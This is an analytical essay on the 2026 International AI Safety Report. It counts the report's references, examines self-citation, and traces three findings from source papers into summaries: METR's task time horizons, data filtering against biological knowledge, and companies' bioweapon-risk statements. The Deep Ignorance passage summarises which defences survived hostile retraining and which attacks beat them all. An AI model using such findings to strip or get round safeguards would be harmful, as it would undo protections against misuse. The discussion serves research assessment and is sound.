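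Part of the outside review may come after publication. On the day the brief came out, António Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage further with it, according to dpa-AFX. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promises to post updated versions at the same web address and list earlier ones there. This is a sensible way to publish quickly, because critics can still get errors corrected and anyone can compare the versions. It works less well for people who never visit the page. News outlets reported the first version within a day, and an official who remembers one of its stronger sentences from the coverage is unlikely to check whether it is still in the latest version.

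## What the reference lists contain

The 2026 Report ends with 1,451 numbered references. They are the best public evidence of which research the writers used. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of that list, the 2025 edition's list or the one in the UN Panel's preliminary report. But the numbering makes it easy to count part of the 2026 list by hand.

### A count that anyone can repeat

Bengio and colleagues number works in the order they first cite them, so the 175 works first cited in section 3.3, on technical safeguards and monitoring, are numbered 1142 to 1316. The section covers much of technical safety research, including training methods, attacks on safeguards, machine "unlearning" (making a model lose dangerous knowledge) and watermarks for AI-generated content.

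The count goes by what each entry prints and ignores anything else a reader may know about the paper:

- An entry that names arXiv or SSRN, another preprint server, is a preprint.
- An entry that names a journal, a conference or a workshop is a conference or journal paper.
- An entry with an AI company as its publisher is a company document.
- An entry from a research institute, a university centre or a public body is an institute or government report.
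- Anything else is "other".
- An entry is the writers' own work if it shows the surname and initial of at least one of the 33 members of the writing group. (The initial matters: the "E. Jones" on three entries is not Cameron Jones, who is a member.)

| Kind of source | Entries | Share | With an asterisk | With a name from the writing group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 95 | 54% | 23 | 14 |
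| Conference or journal paper | 67 | 38% | 1 | 4 |
| Company document | 4 | 2% | 3 | 1 |
| Institute or government report | 5 | 3% | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 4 | 2% | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 175 | 100% | 28 | 20 |

The shares add up to 99% because of rounding. The four "other" entries are a manuscript with no stated venue, a book, a book chapter and a photograph of a chameleon used to illustrate watermarks.

Of the 175 entries, 66 are dated 2024 and 55 are dated 2025, which together make up 69%. Only four are from before 2020, including a 1998 guide from the US nuclear regulator cited for the principle of using several layers of protection.

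The cited work also comes mostly from one discipline. Each arXiv entry in the list gives the paper's subject category, and all 94 arXiv entries in the run are in computer science. Machine learning has just over a third of these entries, and cryptography and security has just under a quarter. Computation and language has 17, artificial intelligence has 12, and computers and society has only four. Anyone who shares Roel Dobbe's worry about the Report's framing could point to that last figure, although a section on technical safeguards should be technical.

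Asterisks mark research from for-profit AI companies and appear on 28 entries, or 16%. Only one of these entries is a conference or journal paper, because the writers seldom mark company papers of that kind. For example, reference 1207, from OpenAI, and reference 1226, mostly from Anthropic, have no asterisk. Reference 1164, an article on Anthropic's own website, also has none, though the chameleon entry has one. Company research therefore makes up more than 16% of the run.

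### How the count could mislead

Some of the 54% of studies cited as preprints had been peer reviewed. The writers sometimes cite the arXiv version of a paper that a conference accepted, as they do with the Google paper on image recognition (reference 47) and a 2014 paper on machine translation that Bengio co-wrote (reference 45).

Some studies appear in the list twice, so it contains fewer than 1,451 separate works. References 57 and 104 are the same audit of the licences attached to AI training data, first as a preprint and then as an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Reference 1156, on how further training can undo a model's safety measures, is an arXiv entry in the run, so the count treats it as a preprint. But the paper passed review, and the writers cite the conference version in the next section as reference 1345.

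Classifying entries by their links rather than their named publishers would also change the totals slightly, to 97 preprints and 68 conference or journal papers. Three entries name a company or an institute as publisher but link to arXiv, and one names arXiv but links to conference proceedings.

Entries in the second category were not necessarily strictly reviewed either. Four are workshop papers, and another, reference 1172, is a one-page opinion piece in *Nature*.

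A bigger problem is that the run omits works that Bengio and colleagues had already cited in earlier sections. Section 3.3 draws on about 40 of these, including *Deep Ignorance*, several system cards and Anthropic's work on training models with human feedback. About a third of them have an asterisk, twice the rate in the run. The run contains no system cards, so a reader who looked only at its 175 entries would underestimate how much the section depends on companies.

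Counting also gives every entry the same weight. One sentence early in the section cites 12 papers for the point that simple modifications can defeat a model's safeguards. An official who reads it will learn nothing about any individual paper. By contrast, the writers cite reference 1149, on the competition to attack commercial AI systems, in five places and base a chart on it.

The percentages apply only to this run of references, because the mix of sources differs between sections. The Report's introduction lists examples of AI models, and 20 of the first 22 references have an asterisk. The section just before 3.3 cites seven company safety frameworks in a row, more company documents than the whole run contains. The section on society's resilience cites articles on disasters, public health and urban planning. Figures for the full list would require counting all of it or sampling from every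 section.

### Countries and languages

The list gives authors' names but not where they work, and names don't reliably show this. A researcher with a Chinese surname may well work in California. Someone would have to open each paper and record its authors' institutions to find the paper's country of origin. One person could probably do this for 175 papers in a few days.

The results could then be compared with figures for the whole field. *AI safety*, a page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, counts English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024. Of these, 21% had at least one author at an organisation in the United States, 12% had one in China and 5% had one in Germany. If the run had the same mix, about 37 of its 175 entries would have an author at a US organisation and about 21 would have one at a Chinese organisation. The real shares for the field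 are probably somewhat higher, because some articles lack information about where their authors work.

ETO also found that China's output grew by 365% over the period and that of the United States by 66%, so a list full of papers from 2024 and 2025 should contain more Chinese work than the six-year average suggests. But in the same data, American articles received an average of 48.1 citations each and Chinese ones 35.5, so writers who find papers by following citations will come across American work more often, even if they have no preference for it.

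All 175 entries in the run have English titles. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues cite a few documents in other languages, such as a Chinese news item about safety commitments by Chinese companies (reference 1114). More often they rely on English versions. For South Korea's AI law they cite a translation from a centre at Georgetown, and for China's governance framework an English story in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. Journalists and translators cover laws and policies, but few people translate technical papers, so the team would probably need someone who reads Chinese or Korean to cite a safety result published only in that language. Only one member of the writing group, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing, lists an institution outside Europe and North America.

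### What studies of the IPCC's references found

The IPCC's lists have attracted more attention, partly because they are so long. *AR6 Quantification*, from TIB, Germany's national library of science and technology, gives a total of about 48,400 references for the seven reports of the latest completed cycle. The library's staff counted them by hand and believe nobody had done so before.

English dominates there too. Carbon Brief's *What 13,500 citations reveal about the IPCC’s climate science report* found that 99.95% of the references were in English. The exceptions were an estimated 11 works: four in French, four in Spanish, two in German and one in Portuguese. (Eleven out of 13,500 would make the English share 99.92%, a difference that hardly matters.)

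The analysis also mapped where the cited papers' authors worked. In most regions, a few countries dominated, such as South Africa in Africa and Saudi Arabia in the Middle East. Europe was a partial exception, although the UK, France and Germany still had many more authors than other western European countries. A continent's average can therefore hide how little most of its countries contribute. Carbon Brief cautions that IPCC authors assess more papers than they cite, and the same is surely true of the Safety Report's writers.

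A more international team may not be enough to broaden the range of languages cited. The share of IPCC authors from institutions in the global south rose from under 20% at the start to more than 40% in the latest cycle, according to Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*. Yet the climate science report from that cycle cited almost only English-language work. Scientists everywhere have strong reasons to publish in English, and those who don't are unlikely to be cited, whoever writes the assessment.

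*From AR5 to AR6* compares the references in the IPCC's last two reports on the physical science. It finds that the newer report drew on work from a wider range of regions and disciplines, with more collaboration between countries, and that research on extreme events had gained much attention. Nobody has yet compared the Safety Report's two editions, so we don't know whether it is developing in the same way.

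The IPCC's references are older than those in section 3.3. Open Knowledge Initiative's *Tracking and Mitigating Climate Change* found that most of the research cited in the IPCC's 2022 report on the impacts of climate change dated from 2014 or later, a span of about eight years. In section 3.3, the last two years alone account for over two-thirds of the entries.

Most of the research in both reference lists is free to read. Open Knowledge Initiative found that 63% of the cited research was free online, compared with 43% of all articles published since 2014. In the run from section 3.3, 95 entries are preprints and another 19 link to OpenReview, where conferences post papers for free, so at least 114 of 175 entries (65%) are free. The real figure must be higher, since many of the remaining conference papers are also free. An official in a country whose universities can't afford journal subscriptions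 could therefore check most of the section's sources.

Sharek and Shah (2021) studied the references in the IPCC's reports from 1990 to 2014. They drew a random sample from each report, sized in proportion to its share of all the references, and recorded features such as the year, the subject and whether the work was free to read. The same method would suit the 2026 Report and be easy to copy, with samples drawn from each section instead of each report. A sample of 290 would cover a fifth of the list, and about 35 of the entries would come from the run in section 3.3.

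For larger studies, researchers need the references in a form that software can read. *An open dataset of IPCC reports' references (6th Assessment Cycle)* provides them in this form for four IPCC reports, sorted by chapter and with the papers' digital identifiers extracted where possible. The Safety Report's list is in a PDF. To analyse the UN Panel's list, researchers would also have to remove its duplicate entries.

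### The writers' own papers

Twenty of the 175 entries, or 11%, include the name of someone in the writing group. Five more include Bengio's. The 20 is a minimum because the reference list shortens long author lists. Eleven entries are shortened, and six of those are already among the 20, so the true number is between 20 and 25.

Seven writers account for all 20 entries. Stephen Casper is an author of 11, and two chapter leads, Maksym Andriushchenko and Ben Bucknall, are authors of five and four. David Duvenaud and Elizabeth Seger have two each, and Rishi Bommasani and Richard Moulange have one each. Several papers have more than one of these writers as authors. The other 26 writers have no visible entry in the run, which is unsurprising, since many of them work on subjects such as labour markets or cyberattacks. Only seven of the 20 papers have a writer as first-named author.

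There are two obvious explanations. The organisers may have chosen these people because they lead their fields, in which case any competent team would cite them. Or membership itself may bring citations, even without bad faith, because writers know their own papers best and can easily add them.

Some of the evidence favours the first explanation. People can evidently appear often in this literature without writing the Report. Peter Henderson of Princeton is an author of six entries in the run, more than any of the writers except Casper, but Bengio and colleagues don't list him as a contributor of any kind. Dan Hendrycks is an author of seven and is listed only as an informal reviewer. Dobbe, another informal reviewer, is an author of two.

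Former writers provide a better test. Seven people with papers in the run, including Yejin Choi and Florian Tramèr, wrote for the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one, according to DSIT's list of authors. Their papers account for 17 entries, nearly as many as those of the current writers. But the 2026 team may have kept these citations from the earlier edition, so it helps to look separately at the papers dated 2025, nearly all of which came out too late for that edition.

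| Date of the cited work | All entries | With a current writer | With a former writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 120 | 13 (11%) | 13 (11%) |
| 2025 | 55 | 7 (13%) | 4 (7%) |

(Two entries have both a current and a former writer among their authors, so they appear in both columns.)

If membership brings citations, the current writers should do better among the new papers and the former writers worse. The figures slightly fit this pattern, but two or three papers could reverse it. The figures also depend on what each person published that year, and all five of Choi's entries are from before 2025. The table is weak evidence that membership has a small effect, and it doesn't support a large one.

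The writers' own papers make up 15% of the preprints but only 6% of the conference and journal papers. The writers may produce newer work, which has had less time to get through review, or they may be quicker to trust a preprint when they know exactly how its authors did the research, or both. A reviewer might reasonably look harder at a preprint by one of the writers than at a published paper by the same person.

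The most useful missing figure is the number of papers that the writers could have cited. The writers' own work accounts for 20 of the 175 entries in the run, but that doesn't show what proportion of their eligible papers the team used. A researcher could list every paper on technical safeguards that the writers published before December 2025 and match each one with a paper by outsiders on the same subject, from the same month and with a similar number of citations at the time. Suppose there were 60 pairs. If the Report cited 15 papers from each group, expertise would explain the result. If it cited 15 by the writers and five by outsiders, being on the team would almost certainly have helped.

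Changes in the team allow a second, much quicker test. Andriushchenko, Bucknall, Duvenaud and Moulange wrote for the 2026 edition but not the 2025 one. Three of Andriushchenko's five entries (1146, 1152 and 1266) date from 2024, so anyone can check whether the 2025 edition lists them. If it does, a team that didn't include him had already thought them worth citing.

The drafts would show which citations a writer added and which came from a reviewer, but only the team has the drafts, and they wouldn't settle whether a writer's own paper was the best one available. To help judge that, several outside specialists could read the claims in section 3.3 with the references removed and name the papers they would cite for each. If they often chose the writers' papers, the self-citations would look justified.

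## Three findings followed from paper to summary

A reference list shows which papers the writers used, but not what they took from each one. To find out, a reader has to compare each paper with the sentences that cite it, and then with the shorter versions of those sentences in the summary.

The 2026 Report has three levels of text. The body of each section cites its sources by number. A box headed "Key information" opens each section and condenses it into a few bullet points. At the front, a one-page list of key developments and a three-page executive summary cover the whole Report. The boxes and front pages contain almost no references, so an official who wants the source of a claim in them has to find the matching passage in the body.

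The three findings below come from an independent evaluator, from a team that includes one of the Report's writers, and from AI companies.

### How long a task can an AI agent complete?

Benchmarks for AI go out of date quickly because new models soon master them. In March 2025, researchers at METR proposed a measure that could follow progress for longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Because the horizon measures human time, a model with a two-hour horizon may itself need much more or much less than two hours.

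They put together 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts, which came to 2,529 hours of work, and the researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. They then ran 12 leading models from 2019 to 2025 on each task about eight times and fitted a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

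Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, so the chance of success is 50%.

OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes at a 50% success rate. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter. If the ratio for o3 is about five, its chance of success on the fitted curve is 80% for a 22-minute task, 50% for a 110-minute task and 22% for an eight-hour task.

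Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons against the models' release dates. In the first version of the paper, the horizons doubled every 212 days, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A revised version that includes o3 gives 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Both figures round to seven months. On that trend, if agents can do a task half the time today, they should manage it 80% of the time two doublings, or about 14 months, later.

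Kwa and colleagues attach several caveats:

- Models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment, although the trend over time was similar.
- The result depends on which humans set the time. On some of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.
- The estimate for any single model is less certain than the slope of the trend.
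- The data can't support a horizon at very high success rates, such as 95%.
- Progress may have sped up since 2024. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days.

The table follows the finding through the 2026 Report.

| Place in the 2026 Report | Wording | Kept | Simplified or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body, section 1.2 | 50% success on tasks of "just over two hours", 80% on "much simpler 25-minute tasks" | Both success rates | The uncertainty of the estimates |
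| Body, section 1.3 | Half-hour tasks "around 80% of the time", with the length doubling every seven months | Success rate, doubling time, the caveat about messy tasks | The confidence interval and the possible acceleration |
| Body, section 2.2.2 | "time horizons on which agents can autonomously operate" double every seven months | Doubling time | Human working time has become the agent's operating time |
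| Key-information box, section 1.3 | By 2030, "well-scoped" tasks that take engineers several days, if the "current rate" continues | The condition and the type of task | Success rate and doubling time |
| Key developments | Agents "can now reliably complete some tasks" of about half an hour | The half-hour figure | 80% has become "reliably"; the doubling time is gone |
| Executive summary | No figure; systems struggle with "recovering from basic errors in longer workflows" | The weakness on long tasks | The whole measurement |

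In section 1.3, Bengio and colleagues warn that an 80% success rate is probably too low for many professional uses, and that the test tasks may overstate progress because they don't involve incomplete information or coordination between agents. The list of key developments includes the half-hour figure without either warning. It also replaces the percentage with "reliably", a word that doesn't fit a one-in-five failure rate by the standard of the Report's own body text.

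The sentence is likely to be true because of the word "some". Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for a model, so an agent that averages 80% on half-hour tasks probably completes some of them almost every time. But a minister who reads the sentence will probably conclude that agents can be trusted with half an hour of programming.

The change in section 2.2.2 is more serious because it alters what the number measures. That section is about loss of control, where it matters how long an agent can keep going without help. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, states that METR's horizon "is not the time an agent can work unattended". The two are related, since longer tasks usually need more steps, and the METR trend is some evidence that agents are getting better at sustained work. But the doubling time of one can't be inferred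 from the doubling time of the other. Bengio had already written of systems that "operate autonomously for longer periods" in the foreword to the first Key Update, which the UK government published in October 2025.

The Report's writers kept the caveat that the figures might overstate what AI systems can do, but left out the caveat that progress might have accelerated. Kwa and colleagues mention this possibility in their abstract. Yet the caption of the Report's chart states that the length of task has doubled about every seven months "in recent years", the period for which the paper questioned that rate.

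Those doubts grew on 29 January 2026, five days before the Report came out, when METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, an update with a revised set of tasks. The doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Over the full series from 2019 it was about 196 days, close to the old figure, because a single trend line averages the slow early progress with the faster recent progress. The writers could not have used the update, which came two months after their cut-off date.

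The difference between these rates becomes large within two years. In that time, a half-hour horizon would grow to about five hours if it doubled every seven months, 24 hours if it doubled every 131 days, and nearly 150 hours, or almost a month of full-time work, if it doubled every 89 days. In section 1.3, Bengio and colleagues expect tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030 on the seven-month trend. On either of the faster trends, tasks of several days would arrive years earlier.

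Later readings fall between the extremes. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling choice that had inflated its estimates of recent models' horizons, which lowered some of them by up to 20%. In May, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon. Also in May, 14 months after the original paper, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

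Researchers also still disagree about what the number means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), published in October, reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks. It finds that the time a task takes humans is a good overall guide to how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. The Report's figures of 25 and 30 minutes are at the upper end of that range, so they may be less reliable than the overall trend.

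### Making safeguards harder to remove

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. An attacker then has to train the model on the subject from scratch instead of recovering knowledge it already contains.

The researchers filtered the training data in two stages. A program first searched every document for words from a list of biological terms. Over 90% of documents contained too few of these words to need further checks. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then read the remaining documents and removed those it judged to be about the unwanted subjects. The second stage took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had caught, about 8% of the main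 training data.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. In the researchers' comparison, "circuit breaking", which trains a finished model to disrupt its processing of harmful material, failed much sooner than filtering.

The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous work, so they didn't test whether anyone could build a weapon. Circuit breaking helped stop filtered models from using dangerous information supplied in a prompt, but no defence the researchers tried stopped an attack that combined retraining with such prompts.

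The paper has ties to the Report beyond Casper's place in the writing group. Seven of the ten researchers, including Casper, list the UK AI Security Institute as an affiliation, and the institute helps provide the Report's secretariat. The Report itself lists Casper under the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper also opens with a quotation from the Report's first full edition about how nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

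| Place | Wording | Kept | Simplified or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Update of November 2025, body | Filtering "can more robustly prevent misuse of open-weight models" | The comparison with other protections | Tests on harmless stand-in questions have become "misuse"; the figures and the weakness to supplied information are gone |
| Key Update, highlights and key-information box | No mention of filtering | The general point that safeguards need layers | The finding |
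| 2026 Report, body, section 2.1.4 | "excluding pathogen data from training", in a list of safeguards | The method | The result |
| 2026 Report, body, section 3.3 | Useful for models that "lack harmful capabilities and resist harmful fine-tuning" | The main result | The figures and the weakness to supplied information |
| Key-information box, section 3.3 | "(such as data curation)" | The name of a broader method | The result |
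| Executive summary | Open-weight models' safeguards "are easier to remove" | The problem that the paper addresses | The method and the result |

The November update uses the paper in two places. First, it combines the paper with another study to suggest that filtering works better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. Such comparisons are a good reason to have a synthesis report, but this one goes a step beyond the evidence, since O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge, not help with weapons. Second, the update follows its favourable sentence about filtering with a warning that protections for open-weight models "remain immature", which stops readers from making too much of one experiment.

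The 2026 Report states the result most clearly in half a sentence in a table of safeguards. Bengio and colleagues add, citing a different paper, that filtering has problems with errors and scale. They don't mention there that a filtered model can use information it is given. This may be the most important weakness for a model that can search the web, because a single search may supply the missing knowledge.

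But O'Brien and colleagues concluded from the weakness that developers should combine filtering with other defences, and the advice to layer safeguards does appear at every level of the Report, including the executive summary. Many other papers support that advice, so it would probably be there without this one. A reader of the summary learns what to do about the limits of individual safeguards, but nothing about the safeguard that held up best in this test.

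That omission matters for policy on open-weight models. The executive summary's statement that their safeguards are easier to remove is generally correct, but an official who reads only that might conclude that a government must either accept the risk or restrict the models. Filtering would be a third option, though only the developer can use it, and only before release. The writers had good reason to leave it out of the executive summary, since the evidence was one preprint with small models, but they could have given the figures in the body.

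If Casper's position helped the paper, it didn't help the main finding advance toward the summary. The Report cites the paper for some side points. One is that an attacker with an open-weight model can work offline, beyond anyone's oversight. Another, for which it also cites two company documents, is that major developers have trained their systems to refuse harmful requests. Many papers could support those points, and a writer might well cite one that he or a colleague had written. This would raise the paper's citation count without giving its results more influence.

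### "Could not rule out"

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards against biological misuse. They gave slightly different reasons. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could "significantly assist" people with "basic STEM backgrounds" in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI said it was treating ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Google wrote that revisions to an earlier Gemini model over the next few months could reach the company's critical level.

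These statements follow from the companies' own safety frameworks. Each company sets a capability threshold, tests its new model, and adds safeguards if the model may have reached the threshold. "Could not rule out" means that the test results were not reassuring enough, which can happen because the model is dangerous or because the test is too poor to show whether it is.

Bengio and colleagues explain this well in a box in section 2.1.4, where they discuss each company separately. OpenAI took a "precautionary approach" with GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent because it lacked "definitive evidence". Anthropic's tests had not found definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but the company couldn't rule out that further testing would. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first Google DeepMind model to set off an early-warning alert. Bengio and colleagues combine these three cases into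 one in most of the other passages.

| Place | Wording | Kept | Simplified or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Update of November 2025, introduction | Testing "could not rule out" that models "could be misused to help create biological weapons" | The doubt, the precaution, the companies' names (in a footnote) | Novices; the degree of help |
| 2026 Report, body, section 3.2 | Models "triggered early warning alerts", or further evaluation might show they had crossed thresholds | The difference between companies; the thresholds | The companies' names |
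| Body, section 2.1.4 | Developers "could not rule out the possibility" of help for novices | The doubt and the novices | The degree of help; the thresholds |
| Key-information box, section 2.1.4 | Developers were "unable to exclude the possibility" that models could "meaningfully assist novices" | The doubt, the novices, the degree of help | The thresholds; the lack of definitive evidence |
| Introduction | Developers were "unable to confidently rule out the possibility" | The doubt and the novices | The degree of help; the kind of weapon |
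| Executive summary | Developers "could not exclude the possibility that these models could assist novices" | The doubt and the novices | "Meaningfully"; the lack of definitive evidence |
| Key developments | Testing "could not rule out" that models could "meaningfully help novices" | The doubt, the novices, the degree of help | The lack of definitive evidence |

To their credit, the writers kept the double negative at every level. In a less careful summary, officials would have read that AI can help novices make biological weapons.

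Two other qualifications were kept less consistently. One is "meaningfully", which appears in some places but not in the executive summary. The word matters because the companies' thresholds concern substantial help. Even a search engine can help a novice a little, and hardly anyone could rule out some help from a system that answers questions about biology.

The other lost qualification is that Anthropic's tests had found no definitive evidence of the dangerous capability. Without it, saying that Anthropic could not be sure the capability was absent is still accurate, but sounds worse. The executive summary partly makes up for this by adding that it is hard to tell how much material barriers, such as getting equipment, still hold people back.

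The wording also obscures how much the evidence varied. In section 2.1.4, the writers report that o3 beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, and that one recent study found AI systems gave "substantial assistance" with tasks standing in for acquiring a biological weapon. The source for that study is Anthropic's own system card. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, though the writers consider them small and out of date. They also mention a study, partly funded by an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, that had not yet reported results.

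### The trial that followed the Report

That further study was probably *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which appeared 15 days after the Report. It describes a randomised controlled trial with 153 participants, which the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund. Luca Righetti of METR, who worked on the trial, is also one of the Report's informal reviewers. The last laboratory session was on 22 August 2025, over three months before the Report's cut-off date, but the results were not published until 18 February 2026.

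Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The judges didn't know who had used AI. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. They included Claude Opus 4 and, from August, GPT-5, two of the models the companies had released with extra safeguards.

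| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks (main outcome) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | No significant difference (P = 0.759) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | Narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059) |
| Steps that a larger share of this group completed | 21 of 22 | 1 of 22 | Suggests that AI helps people to get further |

The researchers then combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore range from a slight hindrance to a substantial help, but a tenfold increase is unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main outcome.

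Hong and colleagues explain why the trial is less conclusive than its size suggests. They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but so few in either group succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, better tools and more skilled users could all increase the effect.

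The trial's result is compatible with an effect as large as 2.6-fold, so it doesn't rule out meaningful help or contradict the companies. But including it would have changed the balance of section 2.1.4, where the newest human study came from a company and pointed to substantial assistance. The trial also gives a reason to be careful with the 94% figure, because a model can outscore experts on written questions about laboratory work and still make little difference to a beginner who has to do the work by hand. This seems to be partly because beginners can't recognise wrong answers. In the cloning task, which involved assembling DNA, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests sooner than the others but asked for the right materials about as often.

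An official who had read only the executive summary would learn none of this until the next edition, unless a Key Update covered it. The UN Panel's report of July 2026 was the first international assessment that could have used the trial. The Panel listed biological and chemical misuse among its evidence gaps, which is consistent with the trial's inconclusive result, but the members could just as easily have listed it without ever discussing the trial.

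### What the three cases have in common

The half-hour figure reached the front of the Report without its success rate, the advice to layer safeguards without the experiment, and the companies' doubts without the fact that one company had found no definitive evidence. Writers who reduce about 130 pages to three have to leave things out, but an omission does harm when it changes what a reader does with the claim. By that test, the worst omissions are the success rate and the word "meaningfully", and keeping either would have taken only a few words.

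The losses change how dangerous or capable AI looks, but not always in the same direction. The word "reliably" makes agents sound better than they are, while leaving out the acceleration makes progress sound slower than it was. Omitting the promising result on filtering makes open-weight models look harder to protect, and the shortened statements on biological weapons are slightly more alarming than the originals. Writers trying to push officials in one direction would presumably have been more consistent.

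Strength of evidence doesn't explain how far each finding got. O'Brien and colleagues ran a controlled experiment that outsiders could check, but their result got no further than two words in a box. The company statements gave outsiders far less to check, yet they appear at every level. This is probably because the companies' decisions were events, which writers can report in one sentence and governments may have to respond to. Half an hour of a programmer's time is just as easy to grasp, but the writers would have had to explain retraining before reporting the 10,000 steps in O'Brien and colleagues' result.

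The same finding also changed between sections. Depending on the section, a reader of the Report learns that agents complete half-hour tasks 80% of the time, that they complete some of these tasks reliably, or that the time they can operate on their own is doubling every seven months. Different people probably drafted these passages from the same paper. The most accurate wording was usually in the body, in sections 1.2 and 3.2, so a researcher who checks only the front pages' description of a result may misjudge how well the writers understood it.

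Three cases can't show how common any of this is. All three concern findings that made it into the Report, so they don't include any papers that the writers rejected. They were chosen to cover different kinds of source, so they may be unusual in other ways. The comparison relies on published texts, which show that "meaningfully" is missing from the executive summary but not whether a lead writer cut it for length, a reviewer objected to it or nobody noticed.

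A fairer test would be to draw 30 claims at random from the executive summary and trace each one to its sources, to see how often the summary overstates the evidence. The test would also trace 30 papers drawn at random from the reference list through the report, to see how often a finding appears in the body but not in the summary.

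## What researchers can do

Researchers get plenty of advice about influencing governments. *The Dos and Don'ts of Influencing Policy* (Kathryn Oliver and Paul Cairney, 2019) collects such advice and finds it fairly consistent (write readably, get to know policymakers) but seldom based on empirical studies of what works.

There is even less evidence about what gets research into international assessments of AI. The assessment bodies have documented a few things that help, and studies of other fields, mostly medicine and climate science, support several more. The rest has to be inferred from past editions of the assessments.

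| Stage | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Start from a published evidence gap | Documented |
| Choosing a question | Check which topics the UN Panel plans to cover in briefs | Documented |
| Writing | Describe methods and limitations clearly | Documented |
| Writing | Put the main number and its key condition in the same sentence of the abstract | Inferred |
| Publishing | Post a preprint | Supported by studies of other fields |
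| Publishing | Share data and code where this is safe | Supported by studies of other fields |
| Publishing | Link the preprint to the reviewed paper | Inferred |
| Publishing | Post several months before a cut-off date | Inferred |
| Making contact | Send a short note to the secretariat or a national nominee | Inferred; the channels exist, but neither is a call for papers |
| Making contact | Offer expertise to the UN Panel | Documented, but without a procedure |
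| After publication | Check every sentence that cites the paper | Inferred |
| After publication | Report factual errors | Documented by the IPCC for its own reports |
| After publication | Tell the people who cited a result when it changes | Supported by studies of other fields |
| Throughout | Avoid exaggeration | Supported by studies of other fields |

### Choosing a question

Researchers can start with the evidence gaps identified in the reports, whose wording often indicates what kind of study is missing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that existing evidence on how AI affects people and societies consists of snapshots, such as engagement figures and case studies. A study that followed the same chatbot users for two years could start to close that gap, which another one-off survey would leave open. The Panel also says that productivity research measures savings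 on existing tasks better than it measures AI's contribution to new goods and markets.

Its section on governance adds two technical problems. Nobody has turned human oversight into a measurable requirement, and tests of a single agent can't detect risks that emerge when several agents interact. A researcher could measure oversight by counting how many of an agent's harmful actions a human supervisor catches before they take effect.

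Some gaps call for work other than developing new technical methods. The 2026 Singapore Consensus sorts its research priorities by policy area. On child safety, Bengio and colleagues call the science "comparatively mature" but write that the field still lacks standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people can't easily remove. A slightly better detector of abusive images may therefore matter less than evidence on why companies don't use the detectors they have. On mental health, they ask for real-world trials with a cautious, gradual rollout, as in medicine.

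The UN Panel also lists subjects for future thematic briefs, including the environment, child safety and the evaluation of governance instruments. It may also cover AI in space, quantum technology, the legal system and financial markets. Research on AI in courtrooms has no obvious place in the Safety Report but might fit one of these briefs. The Panel gives no dates for them, and its first brief was an unplanned response to an incident.

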